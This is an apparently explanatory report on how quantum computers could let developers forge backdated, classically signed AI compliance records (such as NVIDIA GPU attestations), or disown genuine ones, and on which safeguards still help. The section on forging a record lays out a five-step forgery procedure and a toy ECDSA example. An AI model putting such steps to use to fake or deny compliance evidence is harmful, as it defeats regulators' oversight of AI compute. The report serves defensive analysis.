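# Retroactive forgery of classically signed AI compliance records

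## What is a signed AI compliance record, and what does its signature prove?

An AI compliance record is a document that a developer, data centre or chip produces to show that it followed a rule about AI. It may describe which hardware and software ran, where a chip was located, or how much computation went into a model. A signed record also carries a digital signature, a short string of data that lets anyone check whose key signed it and whether it has been altered since.

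Such records have to last, because a regulator who asks in 2036 whether a company kept to a computing limit in 2028 depends on what was recorded in 2028. Most of their signatures are *classical signatures*, whose security rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers (RSA) or of a related problem on elliptic curves (ECDSA and Ed25519). A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Someone who used one to recover a signing key could sign new documents with it and write an old date on them. A *backdated forgery* is a false record made after someone recovers the key but dated to a time when the key was still secret.

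### Hashes, signatures, certificates and Merkle roots

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-384, which NVIDIA uses for its chips, produces a hash of 384 bits (48 bytes). The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash, so a hash can stand in for a file.

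A *digital signature* needs a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. In ECDSA, all users of a given curve share a starting point G, and adding G to itself n times gives the curve's zero point. The private key is a whole number d between 1 and n − 1. The public key is the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times. A computer can calculate Q from d in a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer can calculate d from Q in any useful time.

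To sign a document, the signer hashes it to a number h and picks a fresh secret number k. The signature is the pair (r, s), where r is the horizontal coordinate of the point kG and s = (h + rd)/k, with all arithmetic modulo n. A checker needs only the document, the signature and Q to compute the point (h/s)G + (r/s)Q, and accepts the signature if that point's horizontal coordinate equals r. This works because Q = dG, so the sum equals ((h + rd)/s)G, which is kG.

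A public key is only a number, so the checker also has to learn whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular company, product or device. The key that signs a certificate can have its own certificate, and so on up to a *root certificate*. The owner of a root certificate signs it with the same key it certifies, and the checker must already trust that certificate. This series is called a *certificate chain*.

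A *Merkle root* is a single hash that covers a large collection of records. The record keeper hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the keeper to every record, since a change to any of them would change the root. To show that one record belongs to the set, the keeper hands over the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root. For a million records, the keeper hands over 20 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-384.

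### One attestation record, from challenge to result

An *attestation record* is a statement about a chip's identity and software, signed with a key held in the chip and stored for later checking. Much of the design of NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed its attestation process by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's tools and driver and extracting the reports and certificates that passed through them.

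Typically, a customer rents a machine in someone else's data centre and runs their work in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the processor encrypts and shields from the data centre's administrators. Before sending anything to the GPU, the customer wants evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip with unmodified firmware (the low-level software that runs on the device). A program called the *verifier* collects and checks that evidence, either inside the virtual machine or as a remote service.

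The verifier supplies a random number, called a *nonce* or challenge, which the GPU must include in its signed answer. It also fetches the certificate chain, which has five certificates on the H100. From lowest to highest, they are the attestation certificate, which holds the public key for checking the answer, and the device identity, provisioner, model and NVIDIA root certificates. The GPU supplies the lowest two and NVIDIA's driver supplies the rest. Since a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier uses its own stored copy instead. It then checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, using an online status service that NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes as a real-time check on device identity certificates.

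The keys at the bottom of the chain come from the hardware. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and this key signs the report, while the device identity key signs the attestation certificate. Because the attestation key depends on the firmware as well as the chip, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results its verifier returns, includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

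For the report, NVIDIA uses the measurement response of SPDM 1.1 (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol that devices use to identify themselves and report their state. Gu and colleagues describe 64 structured records inside it, each with the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block identifies the driver and firmware versions.

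To check a firmware hash, the verifier needs to know which hash to expect. NVIDIA publishes the expected values through a public service, in signed files called *reference integrity manifests*. A wiki page of the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards) shows entries in the service's catalogue for GPU drivers, GPU boot firmware, network cards and switches. The verifier checks each manifest's own certificate chain, then compares each measurement with the permitted values. If any measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

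In the last step, NVIDIA's remote verifier returns a signed token containing a true-or-false overall result, the nonce and the hash of a separate, more detailed set of claims. Those claims cover the GPU model, the driver version, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities were on. Anyone archiving the event can keep the chip's report, the verifier's token or both. A reader with only the token has to trust the verifier as well as the chip. Repeating the checks requires the report, the certificates and the manifests. Together these carry at least eight signatures for one GPU (five on certificates, one on the report, and one each on the driver and boot firmware manifests), not counting those in the manifests' own certificate chains, the revocation replies and the token.

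Specialists generally believe that NVIDIA's chain uses ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and NVIDIA's documents confirm this for much of the equipment around the GPU. The five attesting components that NVIDIA lists for the GB200 switch tray, from the management controller to the switch firmware's own security chip, all sign SHA-384 hashes with ECDSA P-384. NVIDIA (2025) gives the same pair of algorithms for devices that report through SPDM 1.1. Each H100 chip has its own elliptic-curve key pair, which probably also uses P-384, though this is an inference from the neighbouring parts. The exact curve matters little, because a quantum computer able to break one standard curve needs only moderately more capacity to break the next size up.

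Other verifiers sign their tokens with RSA. Intel's Trust Authority service uses PS384, or RS256 on request, and Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* includes a sample signed with RS256. An archive covering several vendors would therefore depend on the hardness of both factoring and the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

### Which records exist and which are proposals

A chip attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware and settings, but not which model the customer trained on it, for how long, or in which country. Proposals for AI governance add other records to cover these facts, which a regulator would also want to know.

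| Record | What it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Genuine chip, expected firmware and settings | Produced today |
| Cloud usage log | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Kept today as a business record |
| Training transcript | How a developer trained a model | Early versions in development in 2025 |
| Location report | Approximate position of a chip | Proposed, as a record signed in secure hardware |
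| Signed compute total | Operations spent on a training run | Proposed, needs research |

Chip attestation is already a commercial service. NVIDIA opened its remote verifier for general use on 29 July 2023, with support for the H100, and has since brought confidential-computing mode to its newer Blackwell B200. The service helps customers decide on the spot whether to let the GPU handle confidential work. Once the customer has decided, the process gives nobody a reason to keep the attestation report for ten years.

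Cloud providers already log hardware configurations, chip-hours, power draw and network use to bill customers, tune their services and detect fraud. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative, and put providers' metadata and billing records in the currently deployable class. But one provider's log doesn't cover work in a company's own data centre or the parts of a job that a customer sends to other providers. The provider would also sign the log itself, so the signature would authenticate what the provider recorded but wouldn't prove that the record matches what the chips did.

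A signed total of the computation in a training run, the figure regulators care about, would be far more useful but is much further off. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still requiring research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The simplest source of the total would be the H100's existing performance counters, which engineers could adapt. But the hardware disables them in confidential-computing mode, for which NVIDIA built its attestation, to stop outsiders from using them to infer a customer's data. One metering design in Ansari's review would also check licences with compact ECDSA circuits and public keys in read-only memory, so new hardware would still rely on classical signatures.

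*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal. It would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary processor that observes everything entering and leaving the chip. The processor could sign claims about a chip's approximate location or a model's results on a safety test. It could also sign a claim that a developer trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could support the claim that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a given set of devices. None of this exists as a finished product, and the paper calls for a concerted research effort to develop it.

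Training transcripts lie somewhere in between. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on a credible record of how a model was trained. Their approach runs the verification software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips and uses attestation to show that the software is genuine. Such a transcript has every weakness of the signatures it relies on.

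It is not known whether any regulator archives signed chip attestations, but the available evidence suggests that none does. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had set up an independent technical way to check that these figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. An archive of signed attestations would be at least the start of such a check. The finding covers only three jurisdictions, and it does not rule out a pilot project or a private arrangement with a single company.

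### What a quantum computer changes

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both of the problems that classical signatures depend on. It works by finding a repeating pattern in a function. For ECDSA, the function is f(a, b) = aG + bQ, which anyone can compute from public information. Because Q = dG, the result equals (a + bd)G, which stays the same whenever b rises by 1 and a falls by d. The private key d is therefore the spacing of the pattern. An ordinary computer would have to find two matching values, which takes about 2¹⁹² steps for P-384. A quantum computer can evaluate f over a superposition of all inputs and then apply a Fourier transform, which extracts the spacing, and so gives the attacker d, without listing the function's values.

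RSA fails for a similar reason. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. When successive powers of a number a are divided by N, the remainders repeat with some period, and a short calculation using that period usually gives the primes. In both cases the attacker's work grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so doubling the key length only multiplies the work by about eight.

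Hash functions have no known pattern of this sort. The best general quantum attack is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one item among N possibilities in about √N steps. Finding a file that matches a given SHA-384 hash takes an ordinary computer about 2³⁸⁴ attempts, and Grover's algorithm reduces that to about 2¹⁹². For the shorter SHA-256, it reduces the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸. Both attacks remain infeasible, and moving to a longer hash can restore the old security margin.

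After a quantum attack, the 64 measurements in the H100's report would still identify the right firmware, and a Merkle root over a million reports would still commit its keeper to those reports. But the attacker could forge the signature on the report and the signatures in its certificate chain, including that of NVIDIA's root.

The secure enclosure does not protect against a quantum attacker. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the device wipes its private key if anyone tries to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also require confidential storage so that nobody can falsify claims with a stolen key. Both measures protect against attacks on the device, but a quantum attacker can calculate the private key from the public key Q, which is in the certificate, without access to the device.

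### Why a signature carries no date

The ECDSA check uses the hash h, the signature values r and s, and the public key Q, but not the time of signing. If the holder of the private key d signs the same bytes in 2026 and again in 2036, both signatures pass, and no test can show which is older. The same is true of RSA. A valid signature therefore shows only that someone with use of the private key signed exactly these bytes at some point before the reader received them.

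Many records contain a date, but the date is part of the signed bytes. Intel defines a field named "iat" in its tokens as the time when the service issued the token, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. Microsoft's sample token has the value 1568158598 in that field, which corresponds to the evening of 10 September 2019 in universal time, and an expiry value exactly eight hours later. An honest service copies the issue time from its clock. Anyone else who had the signing key could enter a different time and sign a token that passes the same check. NVIDIA's list of claims for GPUs has no field for the time of measurement, only expiry dates for certificates, which are also set by a signer, the certificate's issuer.

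A better clock would not help by itself. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their design, so that a device can support rules that depend on time. But the clock's reading is still a number inside a signed message, so it is trustworthy only as long as the key is.

The nonce shows when a report was signed, but only to the verifier that chose it. Suppose the verifier generates a random 256-bit number at noon and receives a report containing it two seconds later. Nobody could have guessed the number in advance, so the verifier knows that the chip signed the report within those two seconds. A regulator who opens the file years later cannot tell from the number when it was chosen, or whether there was a verifier at all, because a forger could have picked any number. The verifier's log may show that it issued this nonce at noon on a certain day, but somebody has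 to vouch for the log's date too.

In practice the proof of freshness can be weaker still. On the GB200 switch tray, the nonce is an optional parameter of one of the commands for requesting measurements. If the requester leaves it out, the tray's management controller generates it, and the requester has no evidence that the report is new. Nonces are also short-lived, and Intel warns that one may expire before the process is complete if NVIDIA's verifier responds slowly. A short lifetime suits a check that guards access to a GPU, which needs a current answer, but an archive needs records that can still be verified much later.

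A later reader who doesn't trust the signer can still establish the day the file reached someone independent. A regulator that received a report in 2028 and kept it knows that the report existed in 2028, whatever date is written inside and whatever happens to the key afterwards. If the regulator first receives the report in 2036, it knows only that the report existed by then.

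## How could someone forge a record that looks years old?

Suppose that in 2036 a regulator asks a developer to show that one of its GPUs ran approved firmware on a certain day in 2028. The developer has no such record, or has one that shows the opposite, but it can use a quantum computer. It could forge the record as follows.

1. The developer takes the chip's public key Q from the archived certificate. NVIDIA also provides certificates through a public web service.
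2. The quantum computer calculates the private key d from Q.
3. The developer writes a false report. It copies the layout of a genuine one, fills in the firmware hashes that NVIDIA published for a driver of that period, and makes up a nonce.
4. An ordinary computer hashes the report to h, picks a random k, and calculates r (the horizontal coordinate of kG) and s = (h + rd)/k.
5. The developer puts the report and its signature (r, s) in the archive, next to the chip's genuine certificates.

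The forger signs with the same formula as the chip, so the usual check succeeds. As a toy example, take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with coordinates modulo 17, which has 19 points, and let G = (5, 1). If the chip's private key is d = 7, its public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6). On a curve this small, anyone can find d by adding G to itself until the result is (0, 6). Suppose the false report hashes to h = 12 and the forger picks k = 3. Then kG = (10, 6), so r = 10, and s = (12 + 10 × 7)/3, which is 2 modulo 19. The checker divides h and r by s, gets 6 and 5, and calculates 6G + 5Q. That is 41G, which reduces to 3G because multiples of 19 drop out. Its x-coordinate is 10, which equals r, so the checker accepts the report.

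Only the second step needs the quantum computer, and only once per key. After that, each false report takes a fraction of a second on a laptop.

An NVIDIA chip's report has no time field, so its date has to come from accompanying records such as the verifier's token or the developer's own log entry. Forging the token would also require recovering the verifier's key. The developer can already backdate the log entry without a quantum computer, because it holds the key that signs it. Quantum computers therefore matter most for forging the signatures of the chip, the manufacturer and any outside verifier, whose keys the developer doesn't hold.

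A researcher has already forged signed messages by breaking a key, though a much weaker one. In 2012 Zachary Harris pointed out that Google signed its email with 512-bit RSA keys, which rented cloud computers could break in hours. He used the recovered keys to forge emails from Google's founders.

### Why the false signature passes every test

Exactly one number d between 1 and n − 1 gives the point Q, so the forger ends up with the chip's own key. For a given report, each choice of k produces one signature. If the chip and the forger both pick k at random, they are equally likely to produce any particular signature. Someone else who recovers d can compute k = (h + rd)/s from a signature, but k will look random whether the chip or the forger signed the report.

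Some signing software calculates k from d and h by a fixed formula instead of using a random number. A forger can discover this by working out k for a few genuine signatures, and can then use the same formula to produce exactly the signature the chip would have made. RS256, the RSA method that Intel offers on request, uses no random number either.

*Proof-of-forgery for hash-based signatures* (Kiktenko, Kudinov and colleagues, 2019) explains that if an attacker obtains a signer's secret key with Shor's algorithm, the honest signer cannot prove from the signature that a message was forged. Mistakes in the content may still expose the forger, such as a driver version that NVIDIA released after the record's supposed date, but a careful forger will check for those.

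### One chip's key or the manufacturer's

How much a forger can fake depends on which key in the certificate chain they recover.

| Recovered key | What the forger can produce |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | False reports from one chip with one set of firmware |
| Device identity key | False reports from one chip with any firmware |
| Provisioner key | False reports from any number of chips, real or invented |
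| Model or root key | The same, along with invented provisioners |

The first two rows differ because the attestation key depends on the firmware. The GPU generates and certifies this key at startup, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. A forger with the device identity key can generate a new attestation key and certify it the same way.

This shortcut could expose the forgery. The process that Gu and colleagues reconstructed presumably gives a chip the same attestation key every time it runs the same firmware. The forger doesn't know the fused secret, so they can't reproduce that key. If an auditor has kept a genuine attestation certificate for that chip and firmware, its public key won't match the one in the forged certificate. To avoid this mismatch, the forger would have to recover the genuine attestation key too, or choose firmware for which no certificate survives.

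Someone who wants to change the history of a real machine needs only its device key. A government that had moved a GPU out of a declared data centre could forge reports that make it look as if the chip had never left. But each chip requires a separate quantum calculation, so forging records for 10,000 chips would take 10,000 calculations. A single calculation would be enough to obtain a provisioner key, which the forger could use to issue new device certificates for all 10,000 chips, or for chips that never existed.

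An invented chip's certificates would look valid, with a chain leading up to NVIDIA's real root certificate. Auditors could catch the forger only by comparing the certificates with another record, such as a list of the chips NVIDIA made and sold, and only if someone other than the forger held a reliable copy of that record.

Manufacturers can limit the damage by splitting certification among several keys. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA has intermediate certificate authorities at its manufacturing facilities that certify the devices provisioned there. A forger who recovered one facility's key could invent devices from that facility only. This doesn't protect the root key, which also has a public key and would take about as much work to break as any other key of the same type and size.

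### Which safeguards still help

The usual safeguards assume that an attacker acts in the present, for example by using a stolen key to get into a system. A safeguard helps against a backdated forgery only if someone other than the forger already holds information that the forgery would have to match.

A verifier deciding whether to trust a GPU now should reject an expired certificate. A reader of old records can't apply that rule, because it would reject every genuine record once its certificate expired. The reader has to check whether the certificate was valid on the date of the record, but a forger chooses that date. Expiry therefore rules out only forgeries dated after the certificate expired.

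NVIDIA's verifier reports whether the company has revoked a certificate and, if so, why. Suppose NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate in 2035 because someone may have recovered its private key. If the revocation applies only from 2035, a forgery dated 2028 still passes. If it applies to all earlier dates, the genuine records from 2028 fail too. Revocation does stop the forger from passing off new reports as current, but only once NVIDIA learns of the break, and a quantum attacker leaves no trace on the chip. Kiktenko and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to make successes look like hardware faults or carelessness, much as the Allies hid their success against the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

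The nonce, which is the verifier's challenge, proves freshness only to the verifier that chose it, and a developer who rents GPUs may run the verifier itself. The nonce would help against forgery if a regulator generated it and kept a dated list of the nonces it issued. A forger would then have to use a nonce from the list, and so could only forge reports for times when the regulator had asked for one. If the regulator also kept the answers, the forger couldn't replace them.

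Numbering the entries in a log makes it harder for an outsider to add one, because the number it would need is already taken. If two records numbered 517 turn up, at least one is false, but their signatures don't show which. Linking the entries gives more protection. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) describes a log for AI systems in hospitals, drug companies and banks. Each link is a hash of the previous link and the new record, ℓᵢ = H(ℓᵢ₋₁ ‖ Evᵢ), so anyone who alters, removes or reorders a record changes the last link.

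The keeper of such a log can still rewrite it with the signing key, by changing a record from 2028 and recalculating every later link and signature. Kao, whose company runs such a system, reports a speed of about 35,000 records a second on a single processor core. At that speed, a keeper logging 1,000 AI jobs a day could rebuild ten years of records in under two minutes. But if an auditor wrote down the last link at the end of 2028, the keeper would need to find different records that produce the same hash. Kao proves that this would require a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Nobody knows how to find one for a modern hash function, even with a quantum computer.

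A custodian can let only a few people write to the archive, or use storage that prevents anyone from overwriting old entries. These access controls are probably the most useful ordinary safeguard, because they keep outsiders from planting records even after the signatures have failed. But no regulator is known to archive chip attestations, so the custodian will often be the developer or cloud provider whose conduct is in question. An outsider who wants to frame a developer can also bypass the archive by sending a journalist a forged report and calling it a leaked copy. The developer can point out that its archive contains no such report, but this will persuade only people who believe the archive is complete.

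### Denying a genuine record

*Denial* means disowning a genuine record by pointing out that its signature could by now have been forged. It requires neither a forgery nor a quantum computer. If a regulator in 2036 produces a genuine report from 2028 that shows unapproved firmware, the developer can answer that anyone with a quantum computer could have made it, and nothing in the signature would prove otherwise. Kao makes the same point about audit logs, where a sceptical auditor could no longer be sure that a signature came from the claimed key holder or was made at the claimed time.

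A forged record is most convincing while people still believe that the signatures are sound, so a forger gains by keeping the break secret. Denying a genuine record, by contrast, becomes plausible only once the public knows, or strongly suspects, that someone can forge signatures. Honest developers also suffer at that stage, because a regulator may reject true records of their compliance.

People have already argued over old signatures on emails. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is an anti-spam standard in which the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message, and the receiving server looks up the public key and checks the signature. The check normally happens within minutes or hours, but the signature stays in the mailbox for years. In 2016 WikiLeaks published stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee and people around it, and Google's signatures allowed outsiders to authenticate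 many of them. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019) reports that in some cases this directly contradicted party officials who had disowned the emails. Replacing the keys doesn't remove the evidence, since people archive the old public ones. In 2020 a specialist verified a leaked email from 2015 with a key that Google had stopped using in 2016.

Some cryptographers regard this as a flaw, because it lets thieves prove that stolen mail is genuine. They have asked providers to change their signing keys often and publish each old private key. Anyone could then sign a message that appeared to date from the old key's lifetime, so a signature on a leaked email would prove little. *dkim privates* quotes Matthew Green's wish that Gmail would do this, and describes a private domain that has done it daily for more than three years. In *DKIM* (2023), the administrator diziet released a tool that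 automates the process.

KeyForge is an email signature scheme designed to make old signatures forgeable. Frequent key changes are awkward for mail administrators, so it keeps one long-lived public key and derives a series of short-lived secret keys from a master secret. After a set delay, the server publishes information that lets anyone sign messages as if in the expired period, but not in later ones. The delay must be longer than any message could take to arrive, so that spam filtering still works. A thief watching a mailbox live could publish messages before the delay ended, so KeyForge servers would also forge messages on request, as long as they went only to the person who asked. Anyone with access to a mailbox could then have obtained false messages to it, so the signatures on stolen messages would not prove they were genuine, even if the thief published them at once.

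Breaking DKIM's algorithm with a quantum computer would have much the same effect as publishing every old key without the providers' consent. Email users may welcome that because they need a signature to work for only a few hours, but regulators need signatures on compliance records to work for decades.

The DKIM episode shows that people do disown genuine records and that a sound signature can refute the denial. It doesn't show how often denial succeeds once the signature no longer proves authenticity. *dkim privates* reports no known place where messaging apps that let users fake transcripts give anyone a legal way out. Courts also use evidence other than signatures, and how they treat unprotected records is a separate question.

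### Signatures that can expose a forger

With some signatures, an honest signer could prove that a forgery had taken place. These are *quantum-safe signatures*, designed to resist quantum computers, that rely only on hash functions.

Leslie Lamport's scheme from 1979 is the simplest example. To sign a single bit, the signer first picks two long random strings and publishes the hash of each. Revealing the first string signs 0 and revealing the second signs 1. A forger has to find a string that gives the published hash. If the strings are longer than the hashes, many different strings give the same hash, so a forger who finds one has probably found a different one from the signer's. The signer can then prove that somebody has broken the hash function by showing both strings, which are a collision that anyone can check.

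Kiktenko and colleagues calculated that if the secret strings are δ bits longer than their hashes, the chance that the forger finds the signer's own string is less than 5.22 × 2^−δ. With 20 extra bits, that limit is about one in 200,000. With no extra bits, the chance is at least 37%, and the signer may have no evidence of the forgery. ECDSA is worse, because only one private key d matches each public key Q, and the forger always finds it.

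SLH-DSA, the US hash-based standard that organisations can adopt now, does not include this feature. In *That's not my signature! Fail-stop signatures for a post-quantum world*, Boschini, Dahari and colleagues worked out how to add it to SPHINCS+, the scheme behind SLH-DSA. Signatures would grow from 7,856 bytes to 11,790 if the signer also kept a log of every message it signed, or to 23,580 if it didn't. The log protects against an attacker who finds two messages with the same hash, gets the signer to sign one, and then attaches the signature to the other. Because the signature itself is genuine, the signer needs a record of the original message.

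Such a scheme must also stop a dishonest signer from faking the proof. Kiktenko and colleagues warn that a signer could prepare two messages that share a signature, send one, and later reveal the other as evidence of a forgery. Boschini and colleagues have a trusted body choose the hash function, so that the signer can't pick one for which it already knows a collision. If signers can't fake the proof, the scheme would also make it harder for them to falsely disown a record, because they could be asked for the proof and wouldn't have it.

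The proof applies only to an attacker who calculates a signature from public information. Someone who steals the secret key can produce the same signatures as its owner. The proof also doesn't protect records that already exist, since adding a better signature to a 2028 report in 2036 doesn't show that the report existed in 2028.

### Forging later and decrypting later

Warnings about quantum computers more often concern encryption than signatures. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, someone copies encrypted data today and stores it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. The equivalent problem with signatures has several names. In *Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)*, the consultant Ivezic prefers that phrase to his earlier "sign today, forge tomorrow". Kao and *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) both use "harvest now, forge later". *Poisoned Acoustics* applies the idea to signed lists of training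 data that may be needed as evidence of a model's origins for a decade or more.

The names cover two different problems. Ivezic is mainly concerned with forged software updates and commands that machines would accept immediately. Replacing the keys and algorithms in those machines would solve that problem from then on, but it would not prevent backdated records, because a reader in 2036 would still have to check a 2028 report with the key used in 2028.

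"Harvest" is also slightly misleading for records. To decrypt a message, an attacker must have copied it at some point, but a forger can begin in 2036 without having collected anything earlier, as long as a copy of the public key survives. Genuine reports from the period do make good templates, though.

The holder of a signed record has until the *break date*, the first day someone can forge signatures in its scheme, to get independent proof that the record exists, for example from a timestamping service. This works even if an attacker has already copied the record, whereas the owner of an encrypted file can do nothing to keep a copy secret once an attacker has it.

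## When would the old signatures stop being reliable?

Nobody can yet say when the old signatures will stop being reliable. Engineers have estimated how large a quantum computer an attacker would need, and governments have set dates for retiring the old algorithms, but neither claims to know when such a machine will exist. A mathematical discovery could also break the signatures without a quantum computer.

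### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers combine many *physical qubits* into one reliable *logical qubit*. Researchers usually start by estimating how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates (the most resource-intensive basic operation) an attack needs. They then add the extra qubits and time needed to correct errors on a particular type of hardware. The result depends heavily on the error rate, the chance that a single physical operation goes wrong.

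*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a machine of that size could break an RSA-2048 key in under a week. In 2019, Gidney and a colleague estimated that it would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. The 2025 estimate keeps the 2019 hardware assumptions and saves qubits mainly by calculating with small remainders instead of full-length numbers, storing idle logical qubits more densely, and using less space to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

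Breaking elliptic-curve signatures takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA because the keys are much shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) gives Google's estimate for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to each gate, and overheads add 50%, 90 million gates take about 23 minutes.

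The lowest qubit count comes from the company Oratomic and Caltech. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a computer made of neutral atoms held in place by laser light. Because the machine can move its atoms, it can use error-correcting codes that link distant qubits and pack logical qubits far more densely. But it would be slow. They assume one round of error checking takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in Google's estimates, and a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds.

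| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% |
| Babbush and colleagues | secp256k1 | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest | 256-bit curve | 9,739 | About 2.5 years | About 0.07% |
| Cain and colleagues, balanced | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.07% |
| Cain and colleagues, fastest | 256-bit curve | About 26,000 | 10 days | About 0.1% |

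The 2.5-year figure comes from the paper's timings for each gate, so the 10,000-qubit machine in the headlines would take years to recover one key. The ten-day design assumes the machine can carry out 130 Toffoli gates at once, which its designers call preliminary. Their abstract names P-256, the US government's standard 256-bit curve, but they took their gate counts from Google's circuits for secp256k1, which has an unusually convenient prime. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, found that a circuit working for any 256-bit prime needs nearly 50% more Toffoli gates, so P-256 would probably take somewhat longer than the times in the table.

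Google's team kept its circuits secret and published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The team first published a SHA-256 hash of the circuit, which committed it to that circuit. A program then derived 9,000 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that the team couldn't pick easy ones, and checked that the circuit added points on the curve correctly. The proof shows that a circuit of the stated size passed this test. This is strong evidence for the logical figures, because adding points accounts for nearly all of the work in the attack. The proof doesn't cover the half-million physical qubits, which the team calculated from its assumptions about hardware.

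Google withheld its circuits, but this did not delay others for long. By June 2026 Schrottenloher had published circuits that anyone can inspect, with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates.

Existing machines are much smaller. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts them at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array without computing on them, and have run error-corrected operations on up to about 500. The remaining gap depends on which hardware proves practical. Babbush and colleagues accept that denser codes could reduce their estimate to around 100,000 superconducting qubits, but they consider half a million qubits with simple connections more feasible, because the denser codes need long-range wiring that nobody has yet demonstrated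 in such devices. Neutral atoms don't need that wiring, but operators would have to control thousands of them at once for months.

A Bitcoin thief may have ten minutes before a payment becomes final, but someone forging an old record can let a slow machine run for a year. The forger can also split the work. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced one long calculation on secp256k1 with 102 shorter ones, each using 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Errors are less likely to ruin a shorter run, so a less reliable machine could manage it. The total work was nearly nine times that of their baseline, but at the speed Google assumes, all 102 runs would still take only about five hours. They tested the method by simulating the outcomes of the quantum runs on ordinary computers, and recovered the key in all 563 trials.

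The speed of key recovery still affects how much a forger can fake. At ten days per key, one machine could recover about 36 keys a year, so a forger who wanted to fake the histories of thousands of chips would go after the manufacturer's keys. At 23 minutes per key, it could recover more than 20,000 a year, enough to attack the chips one by one.

### What changes for P-384

Recent estimates focus on 256-bit curves, but much of NVIDIA's equipment signs with P-384, so the resources needed to break P-384 have to be estimated by scaling. Babbush and colleagues say that their circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key length, or roughly 1,730 for P-384. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for a design that uses fewer qubits but more gates. For an n-bit key, it needs 3n + 6⌊log₂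 n⌋ + 19 logical qubits and about 1,056n³/log₂ n Toffoli gates. Going from 256 to 384 bits raises the number of qubits from 835 to 1,219 and multiplies the number of gates by about 3.1.

Applying this scaling to Google's estimate gives roughly 750,000 physical qubits, plus some extra for stronger error correction, and a run time of one to two hours. In *Benchmarking the quantum cryptanalysis of symmetric, public-key and hash-based cryptographic schemes*, Gheorghiu and Mosca (2019) estimated 227 million physical qubits for a one-day attack on P-384 at the same error rate of 0.1%. The estimate for the same curve has therefore fallen about 300-fold in seven years.

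The longer key makes more difference to the small neutral-atom design. Its larger memory holds at most 1,480 logical qubits, too few to run Google's circuits for 384-bit keys. The circuit by Luo and colleagues would fit, but it would take about 50 years at the speed of the 264-day design. A somewhat larger machine, of perhaps 15,000 atoms, could run Google's circuits in two to three years. P-384 therefore adds some protection against the first slow machines but very little against a fast one.

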